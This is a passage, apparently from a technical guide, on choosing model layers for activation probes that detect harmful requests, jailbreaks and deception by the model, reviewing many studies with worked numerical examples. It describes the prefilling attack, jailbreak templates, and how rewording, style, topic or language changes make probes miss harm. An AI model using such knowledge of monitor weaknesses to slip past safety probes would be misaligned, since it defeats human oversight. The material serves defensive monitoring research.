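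| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 86.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26 of 48 | 54% | 87.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41 of 64 | 64% | 87.7% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24 of 32 | 75% | 87.7% | 13.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14 of 24 | 58% | 82.7% | 18.0% |

The chosen layers all lie in the second half of the model, but their relative depths differ considerably even within one model family. Each accuracy is the best of 24 to 64 candidates, measured on the same 600 tasks used to choose the layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was not fully nested. This probably inflates the accuracies by a point or two at most. For a builder, the false positive rates are a bigger problem, because the layer with the best accuracy at 12% false positives may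 not be the best at 0.1%.

In the four Qwen models, a probe trained only on the openly dangerous instructions caught just 20% to 33% of the instructions that were dangerous in practice. A sweep therefore needs examples of every kind of harm the detector is meant to catch.

Another experiment with Qwen2.5-3B shows how a sweep can go wrong when the same case appears in both training and selection data. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 instructions from 650 combinations of an object and a place, with about 15 wordings of each. Whether an instruction was dangerous depended on the object and place together, not on either one alone. With a random split, layer 25 performed best, with an AUROC of 0.905. When they put all the wordings of a combination into the same fold, that layer's AUROC fell to 0.718.

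A control suggests that the probe had partly memorised the combinations. The researchers reassigned the labels without regard to physics, leaving nothing to learn except which combination had which label. The control probe reached 0.735 with the random split, but only 0.398 with the grouped one. It fell below 0.5 because each object appears about equally often in safe and dangerous combinations. Holding out a dangerous combination leaves a higher share of safe combinations for that object in the training data, which pushes the probe towards the wrong answer. The gap between the real probe's 0.718 and the control's 0.398 is still good evidence that the real probe learned something about physical danger.

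However, they chose layer 25 on the random split and didn't repeat the sweep on the grouped one. Layer 25 may be best for recognizing combinations seen in training, and another layer might do better on new ones. The same problem arises with jailbreak data. A dataset that puts each of 50 harmful requests into 20 jailbreak templates has 1,000 prompts but only 50 distinct requests, and a random split will place versions of nearly every request on both sides. All versions of a request should go into the same set, and holding out some whole templates is worthwhile too.

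### The response-time probing study

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared two rules for choosing a layer. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so they can't count as evidence. The numbers below are worth knowing only because they may appear elsewhere without the note.

The probe reads the start of the model's answer instead of the prompt. Its target is the prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the answer, such as "Sure, here's how to", so that the model carries on instead of refusing. Mitra averaged the activations of the first five generated tokens at every layer, trained a logistic-regression probe on each average, and took the layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation. The original training set had only 90 examples. The study reported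 three results about layers:

- In Mistral-7B, cross-validation picked layer 1. On attacks with newly worded openings, however, the probe at layer 11 caught 90.9% of the attempts that produced harmful answers, against 63.6% for layer 1.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at layer 15 had a cross-validation AUROC of 1.000 but flagged every harmless request in the new data.
- Probes trained on the chat versions of the two models fell to an AUROC of 0.717 (Mistral) and 0.700 (Llama) on the base versions, which have had no chat training.

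Mitra concluded that builders should choose a layer by how well it handles new attack templates, not by its AUROC on the training distribution.

Even if the numbers were right, they wouldn't show that layer 11 was better. On the same newly worded openings, layer 1 flagged 67.5% of harmless requests, 50% were flagged by both layers, and 97% to 100% were flagged by at least one. Layer 11 must therefore have flagged about 80% of them (97.5 + 50 − 67.5 = 80), so its higher detection rate could simply mean that it flags more requests of every kind. The contrast in Llama is also weaker than it sounds, because the layer 1 probe flagged at least 95% of the harmless requests in the new data. Comparing layers at a fixed false positive rate avoids this mistake.

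Testing on new kinds of prompt is still good advice. When many layers have an AUROC near 1.000, their ranking is almost meaningless, and only harder or less familiar prompts can separate them. Balani and Panda's results support this advice better, since the best layer shifted much deeper in both of their models with look-alike prompts.

A probe may also stop working when the model changes. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, probes for Llama-3.1-8B reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on enciphered prompts without retraining, after the researchers had fine-tuned the model to read ciphers. The differences between a model's base and chat versions may affect a probe more. Rerunning the old probe on the test set is the minimum check after any model update.

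### How two research teams chose

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes probe by five-fold cross-validation on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, using an early probe design. In a later sweep with a mean-pooled probe, accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then slowly declined, but they kept layer 31. The one-layer difference is unlikely to matter on such a flat accuracy curve.

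The six test datasets came from other sources and played no part in the choice of layer, so picking the best layer can't have inflated the test results. However, the best layer for synthetic conversations may not be the best for real ones. The team also chose the layer before settling on attention pooling, which reverses the order recommended above. They had separate development data for four of the six test datasets, and comparing three or four layers on it would have been an easy check.

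*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers did not have to pick a layer because they joined the activations from all layers into one vector. They still had to choose which type of activation to use, and they picked attention outputs for biology and MLP outputs for chemistry because those performed best.

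The published comparison uses the test sets, so picking the best results may have inflated their scores somewhat. In chemistry, MLP outputs lead the residual stream by too much for that inflation to explain the gap. In biology, attention outputs lead by only 1.5 points of log-space AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 in Gemma-2-9B. Some of the variation between seeds elsewhere in the paper is at least that large, so these leads are weak grounds for choosing attention outputs.

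### How much the layer matters compared with the training data

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to see which design choices affect performance most (*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, 2026). Their probes detect deception by the model, not harmful requests. To train a probe, they gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under two system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation), one telling it to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell the two conditions apart.

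They varied four things and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC went with each:

| Design choice | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% |
| Which tokens the probe reads | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

Natarajan and colleagues got the 2.7% by comparing only layers 20, 25 and 31 of the model's 42, between 48% and 74% relative depth, so it doesn't show that the layer is unimportant in general. Probes at those depths had probably already passed the steep rise in accuracy. Including layer 2 would have raised the percentage, perhaps by a lot. The result does suggest that moving a few layers either way within the middle of the model changes little.

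The pair of system prompts defined the two classes the probe had to separate. In a detector of harmful requests, the closest equivalent is the choice of harmful and harmless training prompts. If the finding carries over, a builder who has found the plateau should spend the remaining time on better training prompts instead of a finer sweep. That is plausible, but nobody has run the same analysis on harmful requests across a full range of layers.

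The study also shows how selection optimism can affect choices other than the layer. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 pairs of system prompts for particular behaviours, such as bluffing or concealment, and tried them on ten datasets. They reported the best pair for each dataset, which gave an average AUROC 0.108 higher than a generic pair. But they picked each best pair on the same data they used to report its score, so a builder who had to choose the pair in advance would gain less.

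### When harmful examples are scarce

Training a probe takes far fewer harmful examples than comparing layers does. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, using as few as one positive example (a spam email or a dishonest answer). They compared training with equal numbers of positives and negatives to training with all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

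With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probe types by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were only 0.000 and 0.007.

However, when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, those trained on 1 to 10 positives with all the negatives had recall 3.1 points lower than the balanced ones. Training on so many negatives may have made the probes fit one kind of email too closely.

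Doubling the number of positive examples with synthetic ones from GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using synthetic examples to increase the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for these models, so a subtler harm could need more examples than this study suggests. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding only 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting improved a probe trained on synthetic data.

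Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed one layer for each model in advance instead of running a sweep, and kept no validation set, to imitate a situation in which every positive example is needed for training. A builder with ten harmful examples might keep five for comparing layers, but each of those five would then change the measured recall by 20 points. With so few examples, it is better to use a layer near the middle of the model without a sweep, or to run the sweep on a related harm with plenty of examples and use the best layer from that.

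### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A builder wants a probe for a chat model with 32 layers. A flag will lead directly to a refusal, so the target is a false positive rate of 0.1%. The builder has 1,400 harmful prompts and puts 1,000 in the training set, 200 in the selection set and 200 in the test set. The selection and test sets also contain 50,000 harmless prompts each. The builder trains a probe with three seeds at every fourth layer and gets these results on the selection set:

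| Layer | AUROC | Recall at 0.1% false positives, average of three seeds | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.941 | 38% | 34% to 41% |
| 8 | 0.978 | 66% | 64% to 69% |
| 12 | 0.991 | 84% | 82% to 85% |
| 16 | 0.995 | 89% | 87% to 90% |
| 20 | 0.996 | 91% | 90% to 93% |
| 24 | 0.996 | 90% | 88% to 91% |
| 28 | 0.995 | 86% | 84% to 87% |
| 32 | 0.993 | 79% | 75% to 82% |

Layers 12 and 20 have nearly the same AUROC, but layer 20's recall is 7 points higher. Layer 20 has the highest recall overall, though its lead over layers 16 and 24 may be due to chance.

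The standard error of a recall p measured on n harmful prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% recall and 200 prompts, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. Running more seeds doesn't reduce this error, because each run is tested on the same 200 prompts. Recall at layers 16 and 24 is within one standard error of recall at layer 20.

A paired comparison is more precise because it uses only the prompts on which two layers disagree. Suppose that, out of 200 harmful prompts, layer 20 catches 12 that layer 16 misses and misses 8 that layer 16 catches. Layer 20 leads by 4 prompts, or 2 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is about √(12 + 8)/200, or 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. At this rate of disagreement, the builder would need about 1,000 harmful prompts before a 2-point lead was twice its standard error.

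If layer 20 catches 20 prompts that layer 12 misses, and misses 6 that layer 12 catches, its lead over layer 12 is 7 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so the difference is probably real.

Layers 16, 20 and 24 are tied. The builder picks layer 16 because it gives a score halfway through the model, then runs the probe on the test set. The probe catches 175 of the 200 harmful prompts (87.5% recall) and flags 56 of the 50,000 harmless ones (0.11%). These are the figures to report, even though recall was slightly better on the selection set.

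The 50,000 harmless prompts may look excessive, but a rate of 0.1% produces very few false alarms to count. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about its own square root:

| Harmless prompts | Expected false alarms at 0.1% | Typical error in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | ±32% |
| 50,000 | 50 | ±14% |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±10% |

Even a perfect result on a small test set is weak evidence of a very low false positive rate. A probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts on average has a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 3,000.

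Using too few harmless prompts can also rank the layers in the wrong order. With 1,000 prompts, each layer's threshold depends on the one or two harmless prompts that score highest there, so a single odd prompt could lower that layer's recall by several points. With 50,000, the threshold depends on about the fiftieth-highest score, which is much more stable.

Labeling mistakes also matter at this scale. Builders usually take harmless prompts from ordinary traffic, and if one in 1,000 of those prompts is actually harmful, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. The builder in this example has only 56 flagged prompts, so they can easily read them all to find out how many are really harmless.

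## Checking that the chosen layer detects harm and not wording or topic

A layer sweep measures how well a probe at each layer separates the harmful and harmless prompts in the builder's datasets, but a probe can separate them without detecting harm. If the harmful prompts come from one source and the harmless ones from another, anything that distinguishes the sources also predicts the label. Researchers often pair AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a collection of everyday ones. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone almost separates the two, and stripped it before training. Balani and Panda got an AUROC of 0.688 on the same pair using only prompt length. Testing on held-out prompts from the same datasets doesn't expose the problem, because they contain the same clues.

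### Why early layers are the most exposed

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that rises with harm and one that is higher when the prompt is a question. In the training data, every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless one is an instruction. At an early layer, the activation contains little information about the prompt's meaning, so the harmful prompts average (1, 2) and the harmless ones (0, 0). At a later layer, the harm number has grown, and the harmful prompts average (3, 2).

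A simple probe uses the difference between the two averages as its weights and puts its threshold halfway between their scores. That gives weights of (1, 2) and a threshold of 2.5 at the early layer, and weights of (3, 2) and a threshold of 6.5 at the later layer.

| Prompt | Score at the early layer | Score at the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | 5, flagged | 13, flagged |
| Harmless instruction | 0, passed | 0, passed |
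| Harmful instruction | 1, missed | 9, flagged |
| Harmless question | 4, wrongly flagged | 4, passed |

Both probes are perfect in the first two rows, which cover the kinds of prompt in the training data. Only the other two rows show that the early probe mostly detects questions.

Measurements of real models support the idea that wording is easiest to read from early layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that early layers strongly encode which word a token belongs to, and that this is harder to recover from later layers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer harm probe separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643).

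The middle layers still encode wording, however. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input token at each layer. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. They also compared each sentence's activation with those of a paraphrase and of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The similarly worded sentence was sometimes closer at every depth, and most often in the middle. This test measures overall distance, much of which a trained probe can learn to ignore, but the result is a good reason to test a middle layer before trusting it.

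### What happens when the wording changes

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind PRISM) presents the best-known case against harmfulness probes. The team hypothesized that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. They trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets.

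The probe's detection rate fell sharply on other datasets. When trained with Alpaca as the harmless class and ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful class, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 0.4% of AdvBench prompts and 0.5% of HarmBench prompts. The highest detection rate across all models and both harmful training sets was 43.4%.

The form of the prompts probably explains much of this collapse. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, but AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, like the missed prompt in the table above. The collapse doesn't always happen. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, where both classes are instructions, and the probes kept a high AUROC on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench and on the harmless look-alikes in XSTest.

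Wang and colleagues then ran three studies to find out what their probes had learned.

1. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same datasets. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.
2. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should pass these rewrites. The probes passed only 8% to 37% of them and flagged the rest.
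3. They had GPT-4o reword the harmless rewrites without changing their content. For AdvBench, the share that the Llama-3.1-8B probe passed rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, and for Gemma-3-4B it rose from 24.4% to 82.7%. Separately, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which suggests that they also react to alarming words.

The second study is the most convincing, because the probes still flag most of the prompts after the harm is removed. The first shows that the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary, but not that the probes rely on vocabulary. The recovery in the third is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that passes anything unfamiliar would get the same result, and these probes did pass most unfamiliar prompts, including harmful ones. Rewording the harmful originals as well would have shown whether the probes were responding to harm or to unfamiliar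 wording.

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets correctly. A model can therefore identify a harmful prompt even when a probe trained on the wrong contrast misses it.

Changing the layer helped a little. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts caught after training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, the other harmful set.

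| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

Every probe missed more than half of the harmful prompts, so for practical purposes Wang and colleagues are right that all layers fail in much the same way. But the first layer was the worst in all three models, scoring 14 to 18 points below the best layer, as the argument about early layers predicts. It still scored 94% to 98% on familiar data, so an ordinary test would have made it look usable. Wang and colleagues compared only three layers and didn't repeat the rewriting study at each, so a layer in between may do better in that study.

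Training on more sources doesn't remove the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and tested on each dataset after training on the other 17. A last-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but only 0.912 on left-out datasets. A separate classifier, using features derived from the activations, identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to predict the label. Using a layer four before the last raised accuracy on left-out datasets only from 81.8% to 82.3%. Both layers are late, so this comparison doesn't show whether a middle layer would do better.

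### Harmless requests on the same topic

Topic is harder to control for than phrasing, because most harmful prompts are about subjects such as weapons or hacking and most ordinary prompts are not. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compiled 450 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

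Schwarz chose layers as many builders would, by training a probe at every layer of each of five models on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and keeping the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate selection set. The chosen layers were between 34% and 75% of the way through the models. Their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on new AdvBench prompts and the harmless XSTest prompts, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

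The errors were worse than those AUROCs suggest. With thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests but none of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, so testing on XSTest alone would have missed these false positives.

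The probes scored the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but their scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Two classifiers that used only the text did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, so the activations helped.

Better training data largely fixed the ranking. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs themselves, keeping both halves of each pair in the same fold, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested. The probes used layers near the middle, at 41% to 54% relative depth, and reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. Schwarz also changed the pooling rule and the type of classifier, so the data may not account for all of the improvement. Text-only classifiers trained on the pairs reached 0.908 to 0.955, so the pairs still contain clues in their wording.

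### Changes of style

The clearest example of data as the remedy comes from a stress test of probes that detect deception by the model rather than harmful requests. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests these probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and a logistic-regression probe read the activations at the last token of the answer. AUROC was at least 0.998 at each model's best layer.

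The next test used eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, sarcasm and formal academic prose. Average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, in the 27-billion one. Adding four of the styles to the training data brought the average back to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively, on the four held-out styles. The activations therefore still contained a usable signal, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probes to learn it.

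The paper also rules out a badly matched layer as the cause of a failure, but of a different one. Probes trained on one kind of deception did poorly on others, such as deception in role-play. To see whether the layer was to blame, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compared three set-ups in the two largest models:

- the original probe at the layer that was best for its training data
- the same weights at the layer that was best for the new kind of deception
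- a probe retrained at that second layer on the original data

Changing the layer and retraining lowered overall AUROC slightly, by 0.048 and 0.028, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. The different kinds of deception apparently correspond to different directions in the activations. Nobody ran the same comparison for style, so a detector at another layer might have been less affected by the style changes.

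All of these numbers are affected by inaccurate labels. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the models didn't always lie when told to. The probes may therefore detect the instruction to deceive more than deception itself.

### Another language

Translating the test prompts changes their wording but preserves the harm, so it is a good way to expose a probe that relies on vocabulary. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a set of probes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes such a test. Its builders trained the probes on English prompts, picked the best layer by cross-validation, and tested in English and Russian.

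The table shows two measures. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes at one threshold.

| Model, as labelled | Layer | English PR-AUC | Russian PR-AUC | Russian macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 14 | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 16 | 0.928 | 0.898 | 0.702 |
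| Gemma 3 4B, base | 34 (last) | 0.935 | 0.715 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 26 | 0.930 | 0.851 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 36 (last) | 0.920 | 0.746 | 0.403 |

The probe at layer 16 has by far the highest Russian F1. This may be because it reads a middle layer, or because it is the only probe on a model labelled as instruction-tuned. That label is doubtful, because the model's listed identifier ends in "-pt", Google's suffix for pretrained versions. If the identifier is right, the two Gemma 3 rows come from the same model, and the layer is the more likely explanation.

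PR-AUC is better evidence about depth than F1. In Russian it is 0.85 to 0.90 at layers 14, 16 and 26, but only 0.72 to 0.75 at the two last layers. The Qwen rows come from one base model, and the probe at layer 26 did clearly better in Russian than the one at layer 36, with almost no difference in English. The page doesn't explain how the two runs differed, so this comparison is only a hint. Much of layer 16's lead in F1 came from thresholds, since layer 14 in Gemma 2 ranked the Russian prompts nearly as well by PR-AUC, but its English threshold suited them badly.

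Balani and Panda tested probes trained on English prompts in nine other languages. When the harmless prompts were unrelated to the harmful ones, AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones, it fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.561 in Amharic, but stayed at 0.93 or higher in the other six. Poor translation doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality by their measure, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. They chose each layer using only English prompts, so a different layer might have transferred better.

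*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues the opposite, that the signal survives in languages with little training text and that a few labelled examples are enough to use it. In Gemma-2-9B, classifiers calibrated with examples from one such language had an average F1 of 0.908 on the others, against 0.912 on the language itself. In Llama the gap was much wider (0.628 against 0.804). Balani and Panda object that this work used clearly harmless prompts, the case where their own probes also transferred well.

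Studies disagree about which layers share a harm signal across languages. In *LASA* (2026), middle layers grouped English and Swahili prompts by harm, while shallow layers and those near the output grouped them by language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found safety signals in eight languages mostly in late layers. A builder whose detector must cover several languages can measure how well they align at each layer. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) did this, then trained a harm classifier at the layer where they aligned best.

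### Checks to run at each candidate layer

These checks belong after the sweep has narrowed the choice to a few layers and before the final test. Each layer's detector should use the same threshold as in deployment. A couple of hundred prompts per check is enough to find large failures.

It helps to first train two classifiers on the same data, one using only the count of each word and the other using only prompt length. If either scores close to the probe, the selection set is too easy to be used for ranking layers, and the builder should replace it before making any other comparisons.

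The limits in the table are rules of thumb, not published standards.

| Check | What to measure | Drop the layer if |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts on dangerous topics, paired with harmful ones | Share of the harmless prompts flagged | It flags clearly more than another candidate with similar recall |
| Harmful prompts in plain wording, without alarming terms | Recall | Recall is over 10 points below its usual level and another candidate holds up |
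| Two harmless collections, such as coding questions and general instructions | AUROC of the harm score between the collections | It separates the collections better than it separates the same-topic pairs |
| Harmful and look-alike harmless prompts in another language | AUROC, then recall and false positives | AUROC falls much further than at another candidate |
| Harmless requests inside jailbreak templates | Share flagged | It flags most of them and another candidate doesn't |

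The third check must use the harm probe's own scores. A new classifier trained to tell the two collections apart would nearly always succeed, as Fomin's results suggest, but its success wouldn't show how the probe behaves. An AUROC well below 0.5 is as bad as one well above it, because it means the probe scores the other collection higher. Some difference is acceptable if one collection contains more sensitive requests.

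If AUROC stays stable in the language check but recall is poor or false alarms are frequent, the problem is the threshold. A new threshold for that language should fix it without changing the layer. The best threshold can also differ between English datasets, so false positive rates need checking on each kind of traffic. Prompt length needs checking too, because Google's researchers found that probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones.

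Comparing layers shows where the fault lies. If one layer fails and another passes, the builder should switch to the one that passes. If every candidate fails in the same way, the training data is the more likely cause, and moving the probe probably won't help much.

In the invented 32-layer example, the builder picked layer 16 from three tied layers. Suppose the checks had produced these results:

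| Check | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts on dangerous topics, flagged | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Plainly worded harmful prompts, recall | 71% | 85% | 84% |
| Same-topic pairs, AUROC | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Two harmless collections, AUROC | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Prompts in Spanish, AUROC | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak templates, flagged | 74% | 70% | 76% |

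Layer 20 is a better choice than layer 16, despite the extra delay. Layer 16 fails the first two checks by margins too large to be chance, and it separates the two harmless collections slightly better than it separates harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic.

All three layers fail on jailbreak templates, which suggests that the training data contained such templates only around harmful requests. The builder should add harmless requests in the same templates and retrain. A 9% false positive rate on harmless prompts about dangerous topics is far too high for a detector that refuses requests outright, so the builder should also add legitimate requests on those topics.

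After adding this data, the builder should repeat the sweep, because a probe that can no longer use a shortcut may work best at a different depth. Prompts used for training can no longer serve as checks, so the new checks need templates, topics and languages that are absent from the training data.

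## Reading one layer or combining several

A detector can also read several layers at once, and the best-known multi-layer detectors score higher than the alternatives their builders tested. It is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from the extra layers, because these detectors usually also have larger classifiers or better-chosen features. Two studies that varied the number of layers but kept the type of classifier fixed found that adding layers gave almost no benefit for detecting harmful or manipulated input.

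*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues that the most informative layer varies between models, and even between prompts in one model, so any fixed choice of layer will sometimes be wrong. This is a reason to try combining several layers.

### Four ways to combine layers

Concatenation joins the activations of several layers into one long vector and trains a single classifier on it. For a linear probe on layers 12, 20 and 28, the score is

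score = sigmoid(w₁₂·h₁₂ + w₂₀·h₂₀ + w₂₈·h₂₈ + b)

In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this probe has 12,288 weights, compared with 4,096 for a single-layer probe. Training fits all the weights together, so the probe can use one layer to correct another. For example, if w₂₀ = w and w₁₂ = −w, the first two terms become w·(h₂₀ − h₁₂), which depends only on what layers 13 to 20 added to the residual stream, and no single-layer probe can isolate that. Anthropic has concatenated activations from every layer of a model.

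Averaging trains a separate probe at each layer and takes the mean of their scores:

score = (s₁₂ + s₂₀ + s₂₈)/3

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used this method for two of their four designs for detecting deception by a model. They trained probes at six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% relative depth, and averaged those with a training loss below 0.6. Since half their examples were deceptive, guessing would give a loss of 0.69, so the rule removes only layers where the probe learned very little.

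Weighting gives better layers more influence. One formula uses each layer's F1 on validation data, f:

α_ℓ = (f_ℓ − f_min)/(f_max − f_min)

score = Σ α_ℓ s_ℓ / Σ α_ℓ

The formula gives layers with F1 scores of 70, 78 and 80 weights of 0, 0.8 and 1. But it also gives layers with scores of 79.0, 79.1 and 79.2 weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, so when the layers are nearly tied, the weights mostly reflect measurement error.

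The last method treats the scores from successive layers as a curve and classifies its shape:

score = g(features of s₁, s₂, …, s_L)

The features might include the layer where the curve starts to rise and how steadily it climbs. A prompt that looks slightly harmful from layer 10 onwards can then get a different result from one that looks harmful only at the last layer.

### SIREN

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combined weighting with concatenation in SIREN, a detector for both prompts and answers. They built it in five steps:

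1. Run labelled texts through the model and average each layer's activations over all tokens.
2. Train a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty on the total size of its weights that pushes most of them towards zero.
3. Rank the numbers in each activation by the size of their weights, and keep the smallest set that makes up a chosen share of the total, usually 60% to 90%. Jiao and colleagues call these numbers safety neurons.
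4. Weight each layer by its probe's validation F1, using the formula above.
5. Multiply each layer's selected numbers by that layer's weight, join them into one vector, and train a neural network with two or three hidden layers on the result.

If a probe had four weights of size 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first two would make up 80% of the total, so an 80% threshold would keep only those two.

Most of the activation values are unnecessary, so selecting among them makes the classifier much smaller, though not noticeably more accurate. Llama-3.2-1B has about 32,700 values across all its layers. A 60% threshold kept 571 of them and gave an average F1 of 84.0, a 90% threshold kept 4,214 and gave 85.8, and keeping all of them gave 85.7.

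Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on four models and compared it with safety classifiers that other teams had fine-tuned from the same models. The table gives the average macro F1 over seven benchmarks.

| Model | SIREN | Safety classifier built from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
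| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN had an advantage because its training data came from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in what counts as harmful, and SIREN could learn those differences. The advantage probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since SIREN also did better on a set of reasoning traces it hadn't trained on, by about 11 points on average for the largest models.

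On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes were in the middle of the model and had an average F1 of about 79, roughly 8 points below SIREN. Jiao and colleagues attribute SIREN's advantage to combining layers. But the single-layer probes were linear, while SIREN's classifier was a neural network with hidden layers up to 2,048 units wide, which they tuned over 32 trials. They didn't train such a network on one layer or a linear probe on all of them, so their results don't show how many of the 8 points come from combining layers.

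Their ablations (tests that change or remove one part of the system) don't settle the question either. Replacing the layer weights with equal ones lowered average F1 by 1.3 points in both models tested, from 85.6 to 84.3 in Qwen3-0.6B and from 85.7 to 84.4 in Llama-3.2-1B. Nearly half of that loss came from OpenAI Moderation, the benchmark with the fewest examples. Both versions read every layer, so the comparison measures the value of the weights, not of the extra layers.

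### HERALD

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* presents HERALD, which classifies a prompt by the shape of its harm score across depth. At each layer, linear discriminant analysis finds the direction v that best separates harmful from harmless prompts at the last token. The layer's score is the cosine similarity between that direction and the prompt's activation:

p_ℓ = (h_ℓ·v_ℓ)/(‖h_ℓ‖ ‖v_ℓ‖)

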